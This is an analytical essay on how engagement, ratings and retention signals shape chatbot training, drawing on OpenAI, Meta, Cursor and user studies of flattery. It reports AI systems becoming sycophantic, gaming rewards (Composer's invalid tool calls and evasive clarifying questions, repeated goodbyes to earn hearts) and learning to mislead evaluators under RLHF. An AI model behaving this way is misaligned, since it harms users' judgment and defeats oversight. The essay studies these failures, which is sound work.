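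On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying ones. These are large improvements, but a model trained against a score may learn what the scorer rewards, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the tests and the training used different scorers. Testing on new messages from real traffic helps, but doesn't solve this problem if the scorer is the same.

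OpenAI also continued to use user approval in training. GPT-5 has a router that chooses which model answers each message, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If a company chooses releases with that goal in mind, it is again selecting for whatever brings people back, and a penalty applied during training doesn't change how it chooses releases.

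OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) added tests for a related problem, emotional reliance on the chatbot. It reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable replies by 65–80%. Later tests, including those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), use simulated users instead of fixed messages.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these simulated users are deliberately difficult, and each conversation depends on the model's replies. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so earlier bad replies lower it even if the last one is good. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A separate test gives the model a question that requires a web search but no search tool, much like the broken booking tool in the experiments of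 Williams and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did.

A simulated user can show how someone might react during one long conversation, but only data from real use will show people gradually coming to expect praise or distrust it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it similarly wrote that online measurements can "capture shifts in live user behavior", while its offline tests focus on difficult conversations close to the worst case.

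## Meta's social chatbots retrained on live traffic

Meta's users can create AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web, and chat with them for company or entertainment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company took the language model behind these characters through 15 versions, the last eight of them after a public launch in July 2024. Meta's stated goal was engagement, whereas OpenAI had wanted a helpful assistant and users' approval helped make it sycophantic.

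### From one version to the next

After the launch, each round took about a month:

1. Meta deploys a version and collects its conversations. It filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and lets no single character supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. Meta trains a reward model on their choices, and smaller models on signals from users, such as a thumbs-up.
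3. A new chat model learns to imitate high-scoring replies, and reinforcement learning then raises its reward-model score further.
4. Engineers compare candidates offline and run a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm.
5. Meta releases the new version, and its conversations supply the data for the next round.

Only the reinforcement learning in step 3 is a policy-gradient method. Meta first used an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then switched to GRPO, which did better in an A/B test. The model writes only the next reply to a fixed, unfinished conversation, and a frozen reward model scores it. Each reply is therefore its own episode, and the response terms are zero. No gradient step can credit a reply for bringing the user back the next day. The main reward reflects what annotators find engaging,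 which may differ from what keeps users chatting.

Users' behaviour affects training mostly through the outer loop. Nie and colleagues compare development to climbing a hill in the dark, because an engagement statistic can't be differentiated. The reward model estimates the local slope, and the A/B test checks whether the last step went up. Population-based training copied parameters from the best-performing models, but each of Meta's versions appears to start again from the same Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Each new version inherits mainly data, including users' conversations with the old version.

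The chatbots are also retrained on messages from people who have used earlier versions. Someone who disliked version 8 and left sends no messages for training version 9, while someone who grew attached to a character may send thousands. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study that followed users over several weeks, found that experience with earlier AI companions strongly affected how people perceived a new one, even a generic chatbot.

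One of Meta's experiments suggests that the drift in conversations affects how well a retrained model does. Engineers trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from older versions. The model trained on the newer prompts got 10.6% more engagement per active user. Each prompt contains an earlier version's replies and the user's answers to them, so the starting distribution $\rho_0$ depends on the deployed policy, and refreshing the prompts is a form of the repeated retraining described earlier. But the experiment can't separate users' reactions from other changes, such as new features or new kinds of user.

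A version's quirks can pass to later versions in the same way. Meta removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so the reward model couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns. That is plausible, but the reward model may also have favoured a bubbly tone that tends to come with emojis. Training on prompts without emojis would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

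### Eight releases

Meta measures engagement by *breadth* and *depth*. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which the average user takes part. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who take part. The table gives the change in each during the A/B test, along with the reward model's win rate, which is how often it ranked the new version's reply above the old version's on the same prompt.

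| Version | Released | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | September 2024 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November 2024 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | January 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
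| 14 | February 2025 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March 2025 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Both measures rose in six of the eight releases, according to Nie and colleagues' figures, though they report seven. Each measure rose in seven releases, but not the same seven. In four releases (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were statistically significant.

Depth is hard to interpret because it counts only the users who took part. Suppose 100 users send 50 messages each, and a new version attracts another 10 who send 5 each. Depth falls from 50 to 46, although nobody is writing less. Depth would rise if a new version drove casual users away, even if the remaining users wrote no more.

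Much of the improvement may also have ordinary causes that don't involve manipulating users. Version 9 was the first to let users ask characters for images, and Meta credits that feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth, nearly all of that version's total. Version 10 let characters send images unprompted. Version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, was much better at answering people in their own language. It did so in 92% of Spanish conversations, up from 58%, and in 90% of conversations in Hindi written in Roman letters, up from 45%.

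### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 showed the biggest improvement of any version when the reward model judged it on user traffic, with a win rate of 70.7%. On internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors, its win rate was only 43.7%, meaning the old version scored higher more often. Among real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%).

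Nie and colleagues diagnose overfitting to the reward model. A reward model is most reliable for replies like the ones annotators have compared. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well, and as these become less like the familiar ones, a growing share of the increase in score can come from the reward model's error.

Meta's reward model was reliable only on data close to what it had been trained on. Trained on comparisons up to September 2024, it picked the annotators' choice 72.5% of the time on September's data but only 57.2% of the time on October's. For live chats between annotators and characters, its accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than chance. The annotators' guidelines barely changed between batches, so the drop probably came from changes in the conversations and replies. Adding the new comparisons to the training data restored the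 accuracy each time. A reward model that isn't retrained may therefore predict people's choices poorly a month later.

To guard against this kind of error, Meta had a second reward model that compares both replies together instead of scoring them separately. It also rated version 12 better, on 66.8% of user prompts, but it was trained on the same comparisons as the first model, so the two could easily share a mistake.

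Meta responded by capping the win rate. It now aims for about 60%, stays below 65%, and treats a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. The cap limits how far one round of training can go before annotators have compared the new model's replies. It resembles PPO's limit on a single update, but applies to a whole release.

The evidence for a 65% limit is thin. Versions 11 and 14 were above it, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected the limit, which doesn't fit version 14's figure. Across the eight releases, the gain in breadth tended to grow with the win rate on user traffic, then collapsed at 70.7%. A single failure isn't enough to locate the limit precisely, and the releases differed in many other ways. The gap looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and under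 11 for every other release.

### Why thumbs-up and continued chatting made poor rewards

Meta also trained models to predict how users would behave after a reply. The two that worked best predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Their scores largely matched the main reward model's on which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues judged models that predict user behavior unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

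Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, because they save it for the answer that follows. The model that predicted thumbs-up therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when people say thank you and good night, so the model learned to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The proportion of positive ratings also varies between topics such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the topic, without evaluating the reply. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier turns.

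GRPO cancels some of these biases because it scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt. A bonus that depends only on the topic or the user's earlier mood cancels, like one of Williams's baselines. A bonus for a topic still matters if a reply can change the topic, for example by turning a chat about homework romantic. The biases towards long answers and warm goodbyes don't cancel, because they depend on the reply itself.

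Another Meta team had already trained on a live signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would get a heart emoji, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the highest weight they tried on the heart reward, hearts rose by 28% in a live A/B test. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the increase was roughly one extra heart for every 3,600 replies.

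But the share of replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, follow-up questions fell by about half, and the helpfulness score dropped by 16%. When one user typed gibberish, the assistant said goodbye repeatedly. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave a heart when they finish a chat.

Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. But none of those versions had been trained on the score, so training had not rewarded them for replies that the heart model overrated.

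Rewarding continued conversation would have the opposite and possibly worse bias. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. Perhaps people who were already absorbed in a conversation prompted these messages. A model trained to predict continuation would still learn the association, and a chatbot trained on its predictions could learn to express romantic interest.

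As a compromise, Meta used the two signals only to rank candidate replies for the new model to imitate. This is gentler than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among replies that an existing model already writes. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared selection with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They used simulated conversations and a reward that combined 26 predictions of users' behaviour. GRPO raised predicted retention more than selection did, but the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and the simulated users showed less insight and disengaged more. They conclude that a reward that is safe for selecting replies may not be safe to optimise.

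When Zhu and colleagues selected replies only for how likely the user was to agree, they got 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the full reward produced. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers interpret as users disclosing less, not feeling better. If real users respond similarly, a company that selects only for retention has little reason to use a more careful reward instead of selecting for agreement.

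### What a week can show

A seven-day test detects immediate effects well, as it did with version 12, but it reveals much less about habits that take months to form. Suppose a new version makes people lose interest, and each day their engagement moves a sixtieth of the remaining distance towards its new level. The average over the first week would include only about 6% of the eventual change. A version with an immediate gain of 5% and an eventual loss of 20% would show a gain of about 4% in the test, and Meta would release it.

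Slow changes of this kind are well documented for advertising. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long test would have suggested. Slow effects can also be favourable. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post quoting the company's data scientists, describes a test in which some Facebook users received far fewer notifications. Their usage gradually recovered, and after a year they were using Facebook more.

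*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured such changes directly. Google showed two groups of users different versions of the search page, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same version. Any remaining difference had to come from the users. People had become more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. As a result, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. The same design could help estimate the response terms for chatbots.

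Nie and colleagues report no such study. If every week's gain had lasted, and each version had been compared with the one before, the eight releases would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. Only a comparison with users kept on an old version could confirm that. Nie and colleagues do show total engagement rising, but they say that model updates weren't the only cause. Meta can run long comparisons. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Facebook has kept a random group of users almost free of ads since 2013.

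That experiment also illustrates why engagement is a doubtful measure of benefit. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, but the two groups valued it almost equally. The median person in the group with ads wanted about \$31 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with about \$32 in the group without.

Meta describes its characters as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but *CharacterFlywheel* contains no measure of well-being, loneliness or dependence. It tracks safety violations and refusals, which would reveal a dangerous reply but not whether a chatbot is slowly replacing a user's friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that heavier use of social chatbots at the start of a study predicted heavier use later, and that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Those are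 associations, and lonely people may simply use companions more. Even the company behind Ash, whose purpose is mental health, used retention as the main outcome of its three-week live test, because symptom questionnaires burden users and many drop out before completing them.

So the published results can't settle whether Meta's characters became better company or harder to leave, since either would raise both engagement measures.

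### Coding tools trained on live use

Programming assistants have more demanding users than social chatbots do, because code either works or fails. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains two of its models on live use, in much shorter rounds than Meta's.

Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, apply the policy gradient theorem to this directly. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

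$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above one quarter. The theorem requires data from the current policy, so Cursor deploys a new checkpoint and collects its data within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

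Cursor trains Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, in a similar way and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in A/B tests 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Training also exposed two flaws in the reward. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so invalid calls were never penalized. Failed attempts at a task did get negative rewards, which made attempts less likely and everything else more likely, including invalid calls. Composer began to make these calls on difficult tasks, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

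The other flaw was that Composer got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, and the share of replies containing edits fell sharply. Meta had the opposite problem, since its thumbs-up signal undervalued clarifying questions because the reward came later. In both cases the reward went to the wrong step. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

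Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work will complain. This is convincing for broken tool calls, which a programmer notices at once, but less so for slow changes in the programmers themselves. Someone who has come to trust Composer may stop reading its edits closely, and would then keep more of them whether or not they had improved.

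## How people change after flattering answers

People can get used to a chatbot's manner, just as a programmer can come to trust a coding tool. The flattery example assumed that users rate flattery higher as they get used to it, and its sceptical version assumed that they rate it lower. Researchers have since studied how real people react to flattering and friendly chatbots, in experiments lasting from a single conversation to four weeks.

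Users with a *fixed taste* for agreement rate it equally highly however much of it they have had. Flattery makes later flattery more welcome if users have a *growing taste* for it, and less welcome if there is a *backlash*. Only the last two are reactions to the policy. A growing taste adds a positive response term for flattery, and a backlash adds a negative one.

### How to detect a growing taste

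The test described earlier, in which people with different exposure to flattery rate identical replies, would be more convincing if researchers randomly assigned people to a mostly candid or a mostly flattering chatbot for some weeks beforehand. With the invented numbers from the earlier examples, and candour always earning 0.6, the ratings of flattery would be:

| Users' taste | After a chatbot that flatters 20% of the time | After a chatbot that flatters 60% of the time |
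|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Growing | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Backlash | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The experiment would also need ratings of candid replies. Suppose that exposure to flattery makes candid replies seem cold, so their rating falls while the rating of flattering replies stays the same. Flattery then looks better by comparison, and the naive gradient pushes towards it. But total reward has fallen, so the response term pushes away from it. Asking people only which reply they prefer would not distinguish this case from the one in the table, where their taste for flattery grows.

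### What people prefer after one conversation

Most experiments so far have measured preferences only once. In the best-known experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot treated the participant's behaviour as justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people with the approving version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

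Another 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their judgment were larger, at 2.0 and 1.5 points, and the effects on quality ratings and intentions to return were about the same. The journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

These experiments show that flattery changes people's judgment and that people like it at the time. The experiments may overstate how much people like it, because the other chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", not just to withhold praise. They also can't show whether people come to like flattery more over time, since each person gave only one set of ratings. People's judgment changed before they gave their ratings, so if a whole conversation is one episode, the standard policy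 gradient already rewards that change.

People may not like an extra-flattering chatbot much more than an ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy and 198 got feedback on emails, each using one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they didn't rate either of the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default model, even though one of them gave correct answers only 8.7% of the time after users pushed back, compared with 59.6% for the default. With about 50 people per version in each experiment, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. Still, the default model already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one benchmark, so people's preference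 for agreement may level off near the amount they already get.

Real users' ratings show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used automated classifiers on over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. The classifiers looked for conversations that might distort the user's beliefs, conversations in which the user handed moral judgments to Claude, and conversations in which the user handed it personal decisions. All three kinds had above-average rates of thumbs-up. The rate was also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

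Users therefore give harmful replies lower ratings mainly when they notice the harm before rating, as with the false restaurant bookings. The pattern held across topics, but the data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, and these ratings, too, record a preference at one moment.

People sometimes turn against flattery within a single session. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that a chatbot that shifted its position to match the user's seemed less authentic and trustworthy if it also paid compliments, but more so if its tone was neutral. If this holds generally, ratings would reward quiet agreement more than obvious flattery, and quiet agreement is harder to detect. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), a study of 100 people, participants whose chatbot agreed with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the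 time. They also showed a small backlash, reporting less trust in it after the task, while the other participants reported more.

### Ratings over several weeks

Two larger experiments randomly assigned people to chatbots that behaved differently and asked them for ratings repeatedly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set the model's friendliness by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activations. At one extreme it was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. Although friendliness isn't the same as flattery, the model's sycophancy score in separate tests rose from 37% to 89% as the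 steering went from very cold to very friendly.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so the rise for the cold versions accounted for about half of the narrowing. At that pace the advantage would disappear after another 12 sessions, though both trends may well level off first. Moderate friendliness scored best throughout, and friendliness made no significant difference to how helpful people found the chatbot.

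The ratings did change over time, and the change is evidence against a growing taste for friendliness. "Backlash" may be too strong a word, because participants seem to have got bored with friendliness more than they came to resent it. Participants also rated only the version they had been using, so the ratings don't show whether someone used to the cold chatbot would have liked or disliked the friendly one.

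In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing flattery itself. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, many involving something unwise they had done or were considering. From the start, participants given the sycophantic version felt more understood by the chatbot than those given the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks.

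The rise in how understood people felt is the best evidence so far that a taste for flattery grows. The chatbot's instructions stayed the same and it kept no memory of earlier sessions, so the rise didn't come from it learning more about each person. But every other measure taken after each session, including mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly. If users give a thumbs-up mostly for how helpful or pleasant a conversation is, this experiment gives no reason to expect them to reward flattery more over time.

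Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend in a similar measure. Their participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with friendlier versions. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the chatbot was rather than how much it agreed with people, half of their participants discussed politics, and their measure also included feeling connected to the chatbot. People may tire of a chatbot that acts like a friend sooner than of one that takes their side, but nobody has compared the two directly.

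### Wanting more of something they like less

Kirk and colleagues' participants found the friendly chatbots less engaging over time but did not become less attached to them. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Those using friendly versions gave ratings 6 points higher than those using cold ones. Sadness increased with every version but faster with friendlier ones, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, people who had used a friendly version were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, friendliness had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

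Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of *wanting* from *liking*, which psychologists also see in addiction. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. A month of friendly conversation did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

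So whether friendliness is rewarded more or less as users react to it may depend on what a company uses as the reward. If it trains on ratings, friendliness would be rewarded less as users got used to it. If it chooses releases by how many users come back, friendliness might be rewarded more. The experiment can't confirm the second effect because it paid people to come back every day, so it measured what they said they wanted rather than whether they would have returned on their own.

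Ibrahim and colleagues also found changes in what people wanted outside the conversations. People who used the sycophantic chatbot had a smaller gap than the neutral group between their willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot. The difference between the groups was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. It appeared early and persisted, but did not clearly grow with exposure.

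The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though it spent no less time with other people. The lower satisfaction was statistically associated with people feeling that the chatbot understood them almost as well as friends and family did. This suggests that other people seemed worse by comparison. If candid chatbots also seem worse by comparison, flattery could lower the ratings of candour, in which case the naive gradient and the response term would point in opposite directions. The experiment didn't test this, because no one in the sycophantic group was asked to rate a candid chatbot.

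Just using a chatbot for personal matters can change whom people want to talk to. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a 28-day experiment in which people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about a randomly assigned type of topic. Before and after the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. Participants could choose both.

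| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The groups differed at the start by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the shift towards AI was still significantly larger in the first two groups than in the third.

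The experiment shows that people changed, but not that flattery caused the change. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, with about twice the odds for each standard deviation increase in validation. But the researchers didn't control how much validation anyone received, and people who confide more probably receive more of it.

### Users who adapt and users who leave

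Users can also respond to flattery by working around it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately bad ideas or by asking the same question in several ways to see whether the answer changed with the wording. Once they concluded that it was flattering them, they told it to be more critical, skipped the compliments, switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with it. One user who had relied on its praise for a project gave up the project after deciding the praise was worthless.

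Others welcomed the praise, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma. By a rough word count, about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and 9% expressed serious concerns. These figures are a poor guide to ChatGPT's users in general, because the researchers searched for ordinary words such as "letter" and "press" as well as terms such as "sycophantic" and "flattery", and because people who post about a chatbot's personality are unlikely to be typical. The posts are good evidence that some people adapt to flattery, but they contain no ratings, so they can't show how much this adaptation lowers the reward for flattery.

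Some of these reactions would never reach the training process. A user who skips the compliments may still give a thumbs-up for the rest of the answer, and one who leaves stops giving ratings at all. Suppose half of 100 users give flattery an average rating of 0.7 and the other half give it 0.3, so the overall average is 0.5. If 30 of the people who dislike it leave, the average among the remaining 70 rises to about 0.59. To the company, this looks like a growing taste for flattery, although nobody's taste has changed. The people who left were still reacting to the policy, but their leaving changed $\rho_0$, the mix of people who use the chatbot, and the higher average hides their backlash.

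People who seek out a chatbot may also rate the same behaviour more generously. In two of Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, 944 people spent five minutes talking to either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. They rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. Yet a language model's empathy scores for the AI's replies did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and those who hadn't. Afterwards, 70% of the people who had talked to the AI preferred an AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. A chatbot that attracts people who want this kind of support could therefore get higher ratings without improving its replies.

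Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among the Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. They suggest that users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, which would be a reaction to using it. But different people may have started leaving ratings, and Anthropic released new models during that time. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because they didn't follow individual users.

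### The missing experiment

A randomised experiment avoids this problem if it follows everyone it assigned, including those who lose interest. Nobody appears to have published one in which people used chatbots that flattered them to different degrees for weeks and then rated the same replies, so the growing taste for flattery in the example remains an assumption.

Ibrahim and colleagues had both parts of such an experiment but used them on different people. Besides the three-week study, they asked 500 new participants to try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, which shows a preference at one moment. If the researchers had offered the three-week participants the same choice at the end, a higher share choosing the sycophantic chatbot in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group would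 have suggested a growing taste for flattery, and a lower share a backlash. With roughly 340 people in each group, they could have reliably detected a difference of about 11 percentage points. They would also have needed ratings of each chatbot to tell whether flattery had become more appealing or candour less so.

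## Graders that are fooled and graders that are retrained

A company can retrain the people or models that grade answers during training, though it can't retrain its users. Training with an unchanged grader gives a baseline for understanding what retraining adds.

### People checking a trained model's answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human feedback. Williams and colleagues pointed to this study of paid evaluators. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which answers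 came from the trained model.

For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. None of these rewards changed in response to the policy during training, so the response terms were zero.

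| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators used the full three minutes for questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not getting lazy. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

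*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes serious problems with the experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

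They then fixed the setting that used the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer Llama model that could handle it, and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or other details of the setup as well as on the missing text.

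The human judgments are still valid measurements. People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and nobody has repeated that part of the study. But the results on the questions now show what happens when a model usually can't know the answer and its grader can't check it. They are a poor guide to ordinary training, though they may be a fair guide to tasks that are too hard for both the model and the grader.

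The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off only about a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. They suggest that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was harder to check. The result also comes from just ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant.

The repaired experiment had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the study shows how often it happens when developers use paid annotators.

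### A grader that depends on the policy

Developers who find that a model is fooling its grader usually collect new judgments on the model's latest answers and retrain the grader. Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters. Because the new judgments concern answers that the policy wrote, $\phi$ depends on $\theta$, and the expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi(\theta)}(x,y)\big]$$

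The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{naive gradient}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]}_{\text{the grader responds}}$$

Ordinary training drops the second term. It freezes the reward model while the policy trains, and new judgments arrive only after the run that prompted them has ended.

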